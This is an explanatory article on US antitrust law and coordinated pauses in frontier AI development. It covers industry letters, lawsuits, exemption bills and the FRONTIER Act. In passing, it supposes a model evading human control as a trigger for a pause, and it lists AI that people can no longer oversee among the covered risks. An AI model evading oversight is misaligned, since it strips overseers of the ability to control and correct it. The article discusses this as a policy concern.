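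It is hard to tell how much safety work competition law prevents. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. However, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. Companies that want legal protection also have a reason to emphasise how much they fear the law.

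### A six-month pause by three laboratories

Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a contract not to begin any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months, and their subscribers sue them over it. Under the contract, an inspector checks the companies' machines, and any company that starts such a run pays a penalty.

The subscribers first have to prove that an agreement exists, which is easy with a signed contract. The inspections and penalties further weaken the laboratories' defense because, as Felstead observes, the terms that make a pause credible also prove that the companies agreed to it.

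The court then has to decide whether the pause is illegal per se. The subscribers would call it a limit on output. The laboratories could reply that they still sell all their existing models, can train smaller ones and have restricted only one input. If the court rejected that argument, the laboratories would lose without being able to present evidence of danger.

Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would have to show that the pause could harm the market. They might cite Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that the three laboratories held about 74 percent of the five leading laboratories' compute at the end of 2025. The three laboratories would then have to show that the pause benefits competition. Arguing that racing is dangerous would probably fail, because it resembles the engineers' argument that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

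They would do better to argue that the pause was a necessary part of a joint project to develop safeguards that would let them release better products later. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions that support a legitimate joint activity. The subscribers could respond that a narrower pause would have been enough, perhaps one covering only models that had failed a safety test.

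If the subscribers won, the damages might be fairly small. Suppose the service had been worth $1 a month less to each of 20 million subscribers than it would otherwise have been. Over six months they would have lost $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. Anthropic alone spent more than 25 times that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Years of litigation and the risk that internal documents would become public might deter the laboratories more than the damages.

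A different design could reduce the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the problem. Letting each laboratory decide for itself whether to stop would carry little antitrust risk but give little assurance that the others would follow. Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, though they would still let one company's failed test reduce its rivals' output.

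### The calls for coordinated pacing

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his three steps. First, laboratories would give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute. Third, the arrangement would expand to non-democratic countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind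 responded favourably that day.

Only the second step clearly requires rivals to agree. Amodei asked the government to mediate or issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Mediation alone might not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials had tacitly approved it.

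Individual companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses needed no antitrust waiver, but they were short and left rivals free to continue.

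*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the customers who sued the four companies on 18 September accept each company's right to slow down but object to "collective restraint". The plaintiffs cite the July letter and the public responses of Altman, Musk and Hassabis to Amodei's essay as evidence of an agreement.

Public support for an essay is much weaker evidence than a signed contract. The customers may also struggle to show what they lost. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search. The consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

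On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures carry little antitrust risk because they don't limit training or releases. But the accord is voluntary, and a laboratory that slows down has no assurance under it that its rivals will do the same.

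### The dispute over an exemption

In July, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect some safety cooperation. It covers risks such as biological weapons, AI that people can no longer oversee, and distillation by China and three other countries. The bill would let companies share information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. Just Security's article strongly supports the bill, and its authors' institute advised the sponsors.

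The bill would protect the three laboratories in the example only if they notified the Justice Department before pausing and proved in court that they had acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. They would have a good chance of meeting this test if they paused after a model had evaded human control. A pause based only on the size of a training run would be harder to defend, and the department could still ask a court to stop it.

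Supporters want a law because agency guidance can't stop private lawsuits. The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats reassured companies, but Congress had to pass a law to remove the remaining doubt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually favours less regulation, has nevertheless asked the agencies to define safe harbours, meaning types of safety cooperation that they promise not to challenge.

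Officials have been less sympathetic to an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion, companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The department was also considering new guidance. Two Biden-era enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed an exemption.

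Their suspicion has an economic basis, because an agreed cap on training saves money for each laboratory that signs it. If three laboratories each spent $2 billion less over six months while subscribers paid the same prices, the laboratories would gain $6 billion in total and their customers would wait longer for better models. A cap set at the leaders' current level could also stop a newcomer from overtaking them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

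The suspicion grew when AI companies reportedly asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed experts whether cooperation to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance on what companies may do. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The panel is too small and informal to show what the profession thinks, but its answers suggest that guidance was still missing in mid-November.

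*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. On 4 December, it was still unclear whether Congress would keep the exemption, because the House and Senate versions differed and congressional leaders had not finished the final text.

### A public rule for every laboratory

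Congress could make private agreements unnecessary by requiring every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions. Obeying a binding law isn't a conspiracy, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an exemption. The laboratories could lobby for such a law together, since US antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

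In the example, a law could require any company planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP to wait for a safety review. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would stop without promising one another anything, and Meta and SpaceXAI would have to stop as well. Such a law becomes more useful as compute spreads, because the number of pairs of laboratories that have to trust each other grows from three with three laboratories to 45 with ten, while the number of companies a regulator has to check grows only from three to ten.

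The closest existing proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources, so a start-up might face lighter duties than Google.

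That partly answers the fear that regulation protects large companies, but Ferguson distrusts both new regulation and the exemption. The commerce secretary's power would also need safeguards like those Sastry and colleagues want for control of compute, such as court review.

Passing a law would take time. The cyber-threat law came 20 months after the agencies' statement, and the world's stock of AI compute would grow about sevenfold in that time at its recent rate. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still revising it in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, hadn't settled how to handle AI legislation.

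A US law also wouldn't bind developers in China, and neither would a private agreement between American companies. Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months, so a six-month pause by US laboratories alone could erase it. Amodei's third step is meant to address this, but it would require rival governments to accept inspections, and he considers it the hardest of the three.
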